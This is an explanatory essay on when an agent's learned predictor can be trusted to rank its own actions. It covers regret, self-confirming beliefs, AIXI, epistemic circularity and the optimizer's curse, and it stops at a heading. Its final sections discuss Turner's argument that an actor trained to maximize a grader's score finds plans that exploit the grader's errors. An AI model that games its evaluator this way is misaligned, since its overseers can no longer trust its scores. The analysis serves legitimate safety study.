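# Whether an AI agent's learned predictor can be trusted to evaluate the agent's own candidate actions

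## How an agent chooses actions by prediction

A model-based agent is an AI system that predicts the consequences of several possible actions and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. The predictions come from a predictor, which researchers usually call a learned world model, that has learned from past data how the agent's surroundings change when the agent acts. A robot arm can use one to predict what its camera will show after a movement, and a software agent can use one to predict which page will load after a click. Errors in the predictor lead directly to errors in how the agent evaluates its options, so anyone who relies on the agent also relies on the predictor.

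Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who argued in 1943, before AI was a field, that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can use it to try out alternatives and so react more safely. In the late 1960s, the program SHRDLU used a hand-built model to answer questions about tabletop blocks. Hand-built models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, asserting that "the world is its own best model". Deep learning revived the approach because a neural network can learn a model from data, without a programmer writing the rules.

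### The parts of the agent and a single decision

A robot that delivers parcels inside a large building might have driven one route many times but never the shortcut through a service corridor. When a parcel comes in, the robot has to pick a route.

The planner first generates candidate actions. A candidate can be a single movement or a whole plan, and in this example the two candidates are the known route and the shortcut. For each one, the predictor takes in a summary of the current situation and outputs a forecast of what would follow. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents this step as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation, the reward and any safety cost, given the current state and an action. The "state" is the agent's summary of what it has observed, and it can leave out facts that matter. A scoring rule then turns each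 forecast into a number, such as the probability that the parcel arrives. The planner picks the candidate with the highest number, the robot carries it out, and its sensors record what happens. The agent uses that record in its next decision, and some systems also add it to the predictor's training data.

Many agents forecast several steps ahead but carry out only the first step, then observe and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control. The agent can use new observations to correct a plan based on a bad forecast, but it often ends up following a different sequence of steps from the one it evaluated.

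A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The whole cycle of proposing, predicting and scoring is a policy, because it produces an action in every situation. Some agents also contain a separate policy, such as a neural network trained on human demonstrations, that suggests candidate actions.

An agent can choose a bad action even when its predictions are accurate, because the rule that scores them can be flawed. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks by replacing the learned predictor with the simulator, which makes no prediction errors. The planner looked five steps ahead and scored each plan by how close it came to a target. The arm succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. A good plan sometimes has to move away from the target first,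 as when a gripper gets into position before grasping, and a score based on distance penalizes that move.

### Return, advantage and regret

Decision theorists attach a number, the reward, to each step of a task. The true return J(π) of a policy π is the total reward that following π would yield on average in the real world. The predicted return Ĵ(π) is the same average calculated from the predictor's outputs instead. If the delivery robot's reward is 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 when it does not, a route's return is its probability of success.

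Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, compare policies two at a time. One is a reference π₀, the known or default behaviour, and the other is a candidate π₁ that the agent is considering. Three quantities follow:

- The predicted advantage of the candidate is Ĵ(π₁) − Ĵ(π₀).
- Its true advantage is J(π₁) − J(π₀).
- Regret is J* − J(π̂), where J* is the highest true return that the available policies can reach and π̂ is the policy the agent chose.

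Suppose the known route succeeds with probability 0.50, and the predictor estimates this correctly. The shortcut succeeds with probability 0.45, but the predictor estimates 0.55.

| | Known route (reference) | Shortcut (candidate) | Advantage of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Predicted return | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

The robot takes the shortcut, and its regret is 0.05. Over a thousand parcels, it would deliver 450 on average, compared with 500 by the known route. A single failed delivery would hardly reveal the mistake, since the predictor's estimate implies 45 failures in every 100 attempts.

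These numbers are one instance of a construction by Zhu and colleagues, in which the predictor errs by ε (here 0.10) on one action. The true advantage is −ε/2 and the predicted advantage is +ε/2, however small ε is. An imperfect predictor can therefore rank two close options in the wrong order, no matter how accurate it is. The loss in this example shrinks with the error, but small errors can add up over long plans.

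Regret can also come from the planner. To separate the two sources, Zhu and colleagues ask what the same planner would have chosen with a perfect predictor. Call that policy π°. Then

J* − J(π̂) = [J* − J(π°)] + [J(π°) − J(π̂)].

The bracket J* − J(π°) is the planner's shortfall, which might arise because its search missed the best route. The bracket J(π°) − J(π̂) is the effect of the predictor's errors. For the delivery robot, the planner's shortfall is zero and the predictor's errors account for the whole 0.05. The effect of these errors can be negative, because a wrong forecast will sometimes lead a weak planner to a better action by luck.

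### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot arm by predicting hidden states, which are arrays of numbers that encode the content of a camera image. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the encoder that produces these states on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained the predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video. The user supplies a picture of the goal. For each movement, the planner samples 800 candidates, keeps those whose predicted states are closest to the encoded goal, and samples again around them. After ten rounds, it sends one movement to the arm. Planning each movement takes 16 seconds. Using intermediate goal pictures in two labs absent from the training data, the arm picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations without predicting outcomes, succeeded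 in 15% and 10%. Each figure is based on about twenty trials, but the gap is large.

Other robots predict video of what a movement would do. In *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model that takes in images and text, proposes a movement, and a predictor generates a clip of the result. Gemini inspects the clip and amends the proposal, for instance by raising the gripper if the clip shows a can about to hit the rim of a basket. The system then generates clips for a grid of neighbouring movements, Gemini ranks them, and the arm carries out the highest-ranked movement. On two real-robot tasks for which the system had no expert demonstrations, it succeeded in 65% of trials, compared with 10% for a version that used the same Gemini model without the clips or the search over them.

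Language-model agents do something similar with web pages. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests an agent in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposes five actions on a page, a predictor describes the page each action would lead to, and GPT-4o picks one. This agent completed 28.5% of tasks on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of web tasks. It completed 21.8% when it ranked five proposals without the forecasts, and 13.9% when it made only one proposal at each step. Slightly more than half of the improvement from 13.9% to 28.5% came from considering several options, and the rest came from the forecasts.

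An agent can also use prediction to choose its tool calls, which are the requests it sends to other software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates how seven kinds of environment respond. Zhu and colleagues use this model to propose revised tool calls along with their predicted consequences.

Language agents differ in how much they rely on forecasts to choose actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes predictors that guide the choice by simulating candidate futures from predictors that only screen or rewrite an action the agent has already proposed. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), a judge model gives each simulated outcome a confidence and a reason, and the agent uses the judge's objections to propose new candidates. The agent in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*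 (2026) chooses at every step whether to simulate an action or execute it, and both kinds of result go into the same running record. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), one language model both proposes the candidates and scores the forecasts, and the agent falls back on its own first choice if the predictor returns no usable forecast for one or more candidates. This fallback does not protect the agent from forecasts that are fluent but wrong.

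### Agents that act without a forecast

Many agents act without predicting the outcomes of their actions. A reactive web agent reads the page, reasons about it, and executes one action without comparing alternatives. Robot policies that learn by imitation, such as Octo and π0.5, map camera images directly to movements. These agents have no predictor whose errors could mislead them, but they can still make mistakes in new situations. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects to new positions, imitation policies often kept reaching for the places where the objects had been during training.

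Some agents use a predictor only during training. Wang and colleagues call this learning from imagination. A policy practises on experience that the predictor generates, and may never query the predictor after deployment. The policy can still retain the predictor's errors, but there are no longer any forecasts to check.

Combining the two approaches is also common. Alrasheed and colleagues had an imitation-trained policy propose eight actions and a predictor choose among them, which raised the success rate across 16 simulated tasks from 65% to 77%.

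### What it means to trust the predictor

Average predictive accuracy measures how well forecasts match outcomes over a set of test cases. The delivery robot has to determine specifically whether the shortcut really has a higher return than the known route. In general, given a predictor, a reference action and a candidate, the question is whether the available evidence shows that J(π₁) is greater than J(π₀).

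High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a predictor can be trusted to evaluate actions, as the shortcut shows, but a predictor with low accuracy can still evaluate them correctly. Zhu and colleagues construct a predictor that is always wrong about a feature of the outcome that doesn't affect reward. Suppose the robot's predictor always gets the corridor lighting wrong, and the lighting makes no difference to deliveries. Its error, measured as a distance between probability distributions, is as large as possible, but it predicts the return of every route exactly.

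A predictor can also be trustworthy for one comparison and not for another. Suppose its success estimates for untried routes may be off by up to 0.10, while its estimate of 0.50 for the known route is exact. An untried third route with a predicted success of 0.80 would still be better than the known route, because its actual chance of success is at least 0.70. The shortcut's predicted advantage of 0.05 is smaller than the possible error, so the shortcut could be worse than the known route. A certificate is a calculated guarantee that the predicted advantage is larger than the possible error.

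Experiments support the distinction between forecasting accurately and ranking actions correctly. Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether a predictor ranks an expert's next movements above 100 random alternatives. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its forecasts but did not extend the range over which the ranking was reliable. The scoring rule caused part of this limit. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* isolates the predictor better. It trained two copies of one language model on the same data, one to reproduce the next page in full and the other to write a description from which a judge model could tell the true next page from a page produced by a different action. On new cases with two pages to choose from, the judge was right 80.8% of the time with the contrast-trained copy's descriptions and 47.8% of the time with the page-reproducing copy's output, which is no better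 than chance. Most of a web page can stay the same whichever action the agent takes, so a forecast can be mostly correct and still not help the agent choose.

Accepting every forecast can lower an agent's success rate. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, adopt every revised tool call from the Qwen predictor. Success rose from 56% to 63% on one tool-use benchmark, NexusRaven, and from 65% to 67% on another, API-Bank, but fell from 69% to 22.5% on a third, BFCL v4. A planner makes the problem worse because it searches for the highest-scoring candidates, and so tends to choose ones that the predictor overrates.

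The evaluation is also circular, because the robot's only reason to prefer the shortcut is the predictor's forecast, which is what is in doubt. Past deliveries do not by themselves show that the forecast is reliable, because the robot made all of them on the other route.

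## What past experience cannot show about untried actions

The delivery robot's log contains thousands of trips along the known route and none along the shortcut. If engineers retrained the predictor on that log every night, its forecasts for the known route would improve. Its forecast for the shortcut might also change, but the engineers could not tell from the log whether it had become more or less accurate.

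The robot's way of choosing routes keeps the log in this state:

1. The predictor's forecasts decide which route the robot takes.
2. The sensors record what happens on that route and nothing about the others.
3. Those records are the only data that could correct the predictor.

The records can correct a mistaken forecast about a route only if the robot takes that route, which it does only if the forecast is favourable. How long an error lasts therefore depends on whether the forecast is too high or too low. In the earlier example, the predictor puts the shortcut's chance of success at 0.55, but the true chance is 0.45. The robot takes the shortcut and logs its failures. After about 400 trips, the gap between 0.45 and the known route's 0.50 is twice the statistical uncertainty, which gives the engineers good reason to doubt the forecast. Now suppose the true chance is 0.70 and the predictor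 estimates 0.40. The robot can stay on the known route indefinitely, because its records there keep confirming the predictor's estimate of 0.50. Out of every thousand parcels, it fails to deliver 200 that it would have delivered by the shortcut.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) draws the same distinction for governments. In one of its examples, a ruler takes one unit of a peasant's four-unit corn crop in peacetime and all four in wartime, and war comes half the time. An econometrician finds that the wartime rate brings in four times as much and recommends charging it all the time. If the ruler does so, the peasant stops planting, and revenue falls from an average of 2.5 units to zero. The ruler can see this loss and reverse the policy. But a government that wrongly expects a good policy to fail won't try it, so it never discovers the error.

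Either overrating or underrating an untried action can be the worse error. Fudenberg and Levine find that wrongly rejecting a good policy does more harm when decision-makers are impatient and don't experiment, but that wrongly adopting a bad policy can do more harm when they are patient. Overrating an action is also dangerous when the harm is permanent. If the service corridor has an open lift shaft, the robot will be destroyed on the first trip that shows its forecast was wrong.

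### Self-confirming beliefs

Game theorists have studied this situation since the early 1990s. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe a state in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be false, because no player ever observes anything that contradicts them. A Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory, also requires correct beliefs about those moves.

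Occasional evidence about untried actions does not always help. Fudenberg and Levine imagine an international agency that sets investment policy for two countries. Each country can grant a foreign investor a monopoly or make it face competition. A unit of investment produces a total benefit of 3 under monopoly, of which the investor gets 2, and 4 under competition, of which the investor gets 1. The agency has both countries grant monopolies. Now and then one government refuses, and the investor moves all its money to the other country. The agency's data then show that a country without monopolies gets no investment. If both countries refused, the investor would invest in both because neither would offer a better return, and the benefit per country would rise from 3 to 4.

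The rare refusals act as small experiments that strengthen the false belief. A partial trial of a robot's plan could mislead engineers in the same way, because one robot's success in an empty corridor would not show what happens when the whole fleet uses the corridor.

Laboratory games suggest that people lose a lot through beliefs they never test. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who rejects an offer knows how much they gave up, but a proposer who offers more than necessary never sees whether the responder would have accepted less. According to Fudenberg and Levine, proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the losses responders knowingly accepted.

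### Why an ideal reasoner can stay stuck

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that even an idealized learner may not escape such beliefs. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every computable environment it might be in, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy π, however poor, some prior makes AIXI follow π for as long as the expected reward from doing so stays above a small number ε.

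The proof starts from an ordinary broad mixture of environments, ξ, and adds another environment, ν. As long as the agent follows the policy π, ν produces the same observations and rewards as ξ would. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The bad prior weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the ratio unchanged, and the agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1+ε). If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure of hell on its first day and still 99% sure after a million observations. Its expected reward for leaving π is then

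value of leaving ≤ [1/(1+ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1+ε)] × 1 < ε < value of staying.

The agent stays, and so it never makes the observation that would separate ν from ξ.

A much milder belief can have the same effect. Suppose staying on a known route is worth 0.50, and the agent believes that every other route has just over a one-half probability of leading to permanent ruin. The agent will never leave the known route, because leaving is worth less than 0.50 at best.

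Such an agent can predict what it does see very accurately. AIXI's estimate of its policy's value converges to the true value as it follows that policy. But in a task that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, a bad prior can make AIXI predict only every third digit correctly, whereas random guessing would get half of them right.

Critics can fairly object that the prior is contrived. Leike and Hutter call it unnatural, though they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory natural one. But the step that keeps the agent stuck does not require a strange prior. Observations cannot distinguish between hypotheses that differ only about actions the agent never takes, so a predictor that has learned from a single route cannot tell which hypothesis is right about the others. The result has exceptions. In sequence prediction, AIXI succeeds if it maximizes only the next reward, because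 the threat of later punishment then does not affect its choices. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, provided it looks far enough ahead.

### Why the log does not identify the faulty part

If the robot performs badly, an outside investigator with its complete log may also be unable to tell how much of its regret comes from the planner's shortfall and how much from the predictor's errors. Zhu and colleagues proved that watching the agent may give no information about the size of either part.

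Their proof constructs a set of two-step worlds. A harsher version of the delivery example can illustrate them. The robot first picks the known route, the corridor or a goods lift. The parcel then arrives either on time, for a reward of 1, or late, for a reward of 0. The known route always makes the parcel late, and the lift always gets it there on time. The corridor gets it there on time with probability 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the investigator does not know.

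The robot's predictor forecasts a late parcel on every route. The planner is also flawed, because it considers only the known route and the corridor. It breaks ties in favour of the known route, so the robot takes that route every day and delivers the parcel late, as predicted. All the predictor's errors therefore concern routes the robot has never tried.

The best available return is 1, from taking the lift. The robot gets 0, so its regret is 1. With a perfect predictor, the same planner would have chosen the corridor whenever the corridor had any chance of success, and would have got a return of 1 − λ. The planner therefore accounts for λ of the regret, and the predictor's errors account for the other 1 − λ.

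| Corridor's true chance of success | Planner's shortfall (λ) | Effect of the predictor's errors (1 − λ) | Robot's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Late every day |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Late every day |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Late every day |

The log is the same in both rows, but the whole loss comes from the predictor in the top row and from the planner in the bottom row.

The theorem implies a lower bound on the worst-case error of any estimate of the planner's shortfall, λ, made from the log. Let the reward for success be c instead of 1, so that λ lies between 0 and c. Suppose the investigator studies the log and estimates λ as x. The log is identical in every world, so x is too. The error is |x| if λ is 0 and |x − c| if λ is c. These two errors add up to at least c, so at least one of them is c/2 or more. The same argument applies to average errors when the investigator uses randomness in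 the estimate. The investigator can keep the error to at most c/2 by ignoring the log and answering c/2, so the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, which statisticians call the minimax error, is exactly c/2. If the investigator only has to decide whether λ is 0 or c, no method is better than guessing at random.

Even infinitely many more days of the same log would not help. Access to the software would not help either, because the theorem already assumes that the investigator knows the planner and the predictor completely. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to planners that estimate each route's value from randomly simulated trips. Every simulated trip ends with a late parcel, so the full record of the planner's search is also the same in every world.

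The robot in this example also cannot tell from its log whether trying the corridor would be an improvement. It has never tried the corridor, so the log would be the same whether the chance of success there was 0, 1 or anything in between.

This worst-case result proves only that such worlds exist. Many real logs contain more information, for instance because the agent has sometimes varied its behaviour. Engineers may also know something about the corridor from a floor plan or from another company's robots. Similarly, the agency in Fudenberg and Levine's example could have corrected its false belief if it had known what the investor earned under each policy, because it could then have worked out that the investor would keep investing. Such knowledge links tried actions to untried ones, but a log of tried actions cannot by itself confirm the link.

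### Checking a gauge against itself

Simulating the shortcut inside the predictor gives an engineer no new information about the real corridor. If about 5,500 of ten thousand simulated trips succeed, the engineer has only a precise measurement of the predictor's own forecast, a success rate of about 55%.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning epistemic circularity, which means defending a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts a well-known example by Jonathan Vogel, in which Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge she has never checked. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. In Barnett's version (*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, 2013), she does this for ten days and infers from the gauge's flawless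 record that it is reliable, even though a broken gauge would have had the same record.

Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Titelbaum argues in *Tell Me You Love Me* that her investigation could not have gone against the gauge, and that an investigation that cannot undermine a claim cannot support it either. He compares her to a king who tries to find out whether his jester is a ladies' man by ordering him to describe his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has had none. The king will hear love stories either way. Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake comes earlier. She had no reason to trust the gauge, so she was not justified in believing on the first day that the tank was full. If Barnett is right, an agent that relies on an unchecked forecast about the shortcut makes the same mistake, even if nobody later uses the forecast as evidence that the predictor is reliable.

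One serious reply is that human beings cannot avoid this kind of circle. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers how someone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious test is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many are true, but this relies on perception. To check the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the window, someone has to look out of the window or at a photograph. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from the source itself. He finds it plausible that memory and reasoning are basic too.

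Alston concludes that the circularity is less damaging than it looks. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that their eyes are reliable, then the premises of the track-record argument are justified and can justify its conclusion. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues further that if such circularity always made an argument bad, nobody could give a good argument that anything, including a car, is reliable.

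The reply does little to help someone judge a predictor. Alston accepts that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade a person who really doubts the source. He later added, in a passage the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that crystal-ball gazers could use the same defence, because a reliable ball's own record can show that it is reliable. He said this defence gives people "a stone instead of bread", because they ask about reliability in order to tell good sources from bad ones.

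The robot's predictor is also not basic in Alston's sense, because its forecasts can be checked by other means. Roxanne can put a dipstick in the tank, and the robot can drive down the corridor while its sensors record whether the parcel arrives. That check depends on the sensors and on the eyesight of whoever reads the record, but not on the forecast being tested.

### What consistency checks and trials can add

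Comparing a predictor's outputs with each other can still reveal mistakes. Suppose the predictor gives the robot a 0.9 chance of getting through each of three stages of the shortcut, given that it got through the earlier ones. These forecasts imply a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, for the whole trip. If the predictor also forecasts 0.55 for the whole trip, the engineers know that at least one of its forecasts is wrong without sending the robot anywhere.

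Agreement between the forecasts would prove much less. The philosopher Alvin Goldman observed that if vision erred at random, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs and people would notice. But systematic error need not produce any inconsistency. A predictor that always assumes the corridor's fire door is open can give consistent forecasts for every stage and every trip, and all of them will be wrong if the door is locked. The same limit applies when a language model checks its own answer.

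Deliberate trials can supply the evidence that the log lacks. In the three-route example, repeated trips down the corridor would reveal its success rate, and so the value of λ. Zhu and colleagues calculate how many trials are enough to separate the planner's shortfall from the predictor's errors. The engineers run three policies: the one the robot uses, the one its planner would have chosen with a perfect predictor, and one known to be close to the best. For returns between 0 and 1, about 960 independent trials of each policy are enough to measure the effect of the predictor's errors to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated worlds, targeted trials raised the accuracy of attributing failures to the planner or the predictor from 50.25%, about chance, to 100%.

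Outside a simulation, engineers may not know what the planner would have chosen with a perfect predictor. Comparing the shortcut with the known route is simpler because it requires only trips along both.

Long plans are harder to test. Fudenberg and Levine report that patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what happens one step away from their usual behaviour, but those about two or more steps away can persist. Players rarely reach those later situations, so they gain little by experimenting there. A robot could likewise try the corridor's entrance often enough to predict it well and still have no data on the passage behind the second door.

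Trials can also be dangerous. One way to help AIXI overcome a bad prior is to add a separate rule that makes it explore. Leike and Hutter discuss one such agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever prior it starts with. But it has to take exploratory actions that it already expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. A failed trip down the corridor may lose only a parcel, but a software agent that tests a deletion command on the only copy of a customer's records cannot undo the result. Engineers have to test such actions on a copy or leave them untried.

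## How choosing the best-looking plan favours errors

Even if a robot's forecasts for untried routes are right on average, its forecast for the route it picks will on average be too high. This is because the robot picks the route with the highest forecast, and a route is more likely to have the highest forecast if the predictor has overrated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options, such as investments, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. An executive who always takes that advice should expect the chosen options to be worth less on average than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

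### How large the overestimate is

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write Jᵢ for the true return of plan i and Ĵᵢ for its predicted return. Let s be the plan with the highest predicted return and b the plan with the highest true return. Then

Ĵₛ − Jₛ ≥ Ĵₛ − J_b ≥ Ĵ_b − J_b.

The first inequality holds because b has the highest true return, and the second because s has the highest prediction. The predictor's errors don't affect which plan is b, so the right-hand side averages zero if the predictions are unbiased. The left-hand side, which is the overestimate of the chosen plan, therefore averages at least zero. It averages more than zero whenever errors can lift another plan's prediction above b's.

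The size of the overestimate is easiest to calculate when all n plans are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1. The largest of the n errors is below x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. If f is the height of the bell curve, the largest error averages

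∫ x · n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x) dx.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Suppose the delivery robot's forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, and every untried route really succeeds half the time. On average, the best-looking of ten routes will have a forecast of 0.65, and the best-looking of a thousand a forecast of 0.82.

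Overestimating the winning plan does harm when the robot compares it with an action whose return it already knows. If the robot is only choosing among equally good plans, it loses nothing by picking any of them. For example, suppose the known route succeeds half the time and ten untried shortcuts each succeed 45% of the time. Each shortcut has a 31% chance of getting a forecast above 50%, but there is a 97.5% chance that at least one of the ten does, so the robot will almost always leave the better route. On average, the winning shortcut's forecast is 10 percentage points above the known route's success rate, while its true success rate is 5 points below.

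The overestimate shrinks when the plans differ in quality, because the best plan then often looks best even without a favourable error. Smith and Winkler simulated three plans with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. For Δ = 1, the average overestimate was 0.54. The paper originally gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. For Δ = 2, a planner picks the best plan 92% of the time and still overestimates the value of the plan it picks by 0.21 on average.

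Errors that the plans share also reduce the effect. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good plans whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the chosen plan's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because the decision-maker picks an overestimated plan whenever there is one. If the two errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overestimate is zero. The planner in Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC samples 800 movements for a robot arm, and their estimates probably share many errors, because a predictor that misjudges where the cup is will do so for most of the movements. The table would therefore exaggerate the overestimate for such a planner if its errors were otherwise normally distributed.

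### Correcting the predictions

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior estimate by Bayes' rule. Suppose the true returns of plans of a certain kind follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the prediction errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of a plan's true return is then

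m + w(Ĵ − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the true returns and the errors vary equally, τ equals σ and w is one half. On average, half of the winner's apparent lead over a typical plan is then real. For ten routes with m = 0.50 and both standard deviations at 0.10, the highest forecast averages 0.72. That route's corrected estimate and true chance of success both average 0.61.

The correction works even though the robot chose the route for its high forecast. Bayes' rule gives the expected true return of each route given all the forecasts. The robot's choice depends only on those forecasts, so knowing which route it chose adds no information.

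If every plan has the same m, τ and σ, the correction leaves their order unchanged. It can still change whether the agent chooses the top plan or the reference action, because the reference action needs no such adjustment. For example, a shortcut with a 72% forecast chance of success looks better than a known route that succeeds 65% of the time, but it looks worse once the correction lowers its forecast to 61%.

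When some predictions are noisier than others, correcting them can also change their order. A reader discussing the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with a number. One box is marked 50 and contains exactly 50 coins. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their marked numbers are the true count plus the difference between two 20-sided dice, rolled separately for each box. They are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Choosing the box with the highest number therefore yields five fewer coins than choosing the box marked 50. Suppose the chooser had known that boxes like these usually hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5. The dice add noise with a standard deviation of about 8, so w, the weight given to the marked number, is about 0.27, and the corrected estimate for the box marked 60 is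 49. The chooser would then pick the box marked 50, which needs no correction.

The method requires the chooser to know m, τ and σ, and Ben-Haim objects that it's unclear where these distributions would come from. An agent can measure σ on familiar actions, but its errors on unfamiliar ones may be much larger.

The correction can fail if the planner underestimates the errors for even a few plans. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. The predictor's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 for 990 of them, but a standard deviation of 5 for the other ten, which fall outside its training data. The planner cannot distinguish these ten from the rest, so it halves every plan's lead over the average. One of the ten gets the highest score about 87% of the time. If that plan scores 8 above the average, halving reduces its lead to 4, but the right multiplier,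 w, is 1/26, which gives an expected lead of about 0.3.

In this example, searching more widely makes the agent's choices worse. The plan it picks from all 1,000 is actually about 0.6 better than average. If it had picked the highest-scoring of ten random plans, its choice would have been just over 1 better than average, because a random ten usually contains none of the badly predicted plans. If the error sizes had been accurate for every plan, the wider search would have done much better than the narrower one, picking a plan that was actually 2.3 better than average.

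### Searching a large space of plans

If errors were independent and normally distributed, even a very large search would be fairly safe, because going from a thousand equally good plans to a million would raise the average overestimate only from 3.24 to 4.86 standard deviations. Two features of real planners make the overestimate larger than this.

A learned predictor can be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Suppose that one of a delivery robot's million possible movement plans sends it into a glass door, and the predictor, trained without any examples of glass, forecasts that the delivery is certain to succeed. A planner that samples ten plans at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of considering this one, whereas a planner that checks all million will consider it and, if no other forecast is as high, choose it. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with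 their length. With ten options at each step, there are a million six-step plans.

Planners also seldom sample at random. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner, for example, keeps sampling around its highest-scoring candidates. Other planners calculate which small change to a plan would raise its score fastest, and make that change. Both methods move towards higher scores, even when a score rises only because the predictor is overrating the plan. In machine learning, an input that makes a model fail is called adversarial if it was found by search. The searcher is usually an attacker, but an agent's own planner can find such inputs without anyone intending it to.

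### Valuing an outcome and valuing a high score

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that developers should not build agents whose goal is to find the plan with the highest evaluation. These agents have an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. In the agents discussed here, the grader is the predictor together with the scoring rule.

He gives the example of engineers who want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they train the actor to find plans with high grades. The actor's goal is then to get a high grade, either with a plan that makes many diamonds or with one that causes the grader to overestimate. He argues that in a large enough space of plans, some plan that exploits the grader's errors will probably get a higher grade than any plan that doesn't, and a capable actor will find it. To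 prevent this, the engineers would need a grader that gives sensible grades to every plan the actor could devise.

Turner put the probability that nobody will train a grader able to withstand an actor of similar intelligence at about 95%, and at about 90% even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent. He argues that evaluating a plan is no longer easier than devising one when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it. This would undermine the common assumption that a grader could stay ahead of the actor as both improve.

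He illustrates the alternative with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and therefore overrates time spent near the teacher, so he studies a little less to spend time there. Much later he works out that his model of his mother would give a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard a rating of ten million. The second child has no use for the scribbles, because they wouldn't help him learn anything.

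The second child also evaluates plans. In a longer version of the story, he expects his friends' talk about a video game to distract him in his next class, so he walks away and starts a conversation about homework. He judges this plan to be better than staying, but he uses that judgement only as a means of paying attention in class. Turner distinguishes an agent that uses evaluations to get an outcome from an agent that wants a high evaluation as its outcome. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is the first kind of agent.

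The argument depends on some bad plans getting very high scores, which Turner makes plausible but does not prove. He accepts that the problem should be mild if the agent has only a few possible actions. He also accepts that if scores have a maximum, some good plans may reach it. The severity of the problem then depends on how many bad plans also reach it, and he expects that many would.

### Replies to the argument

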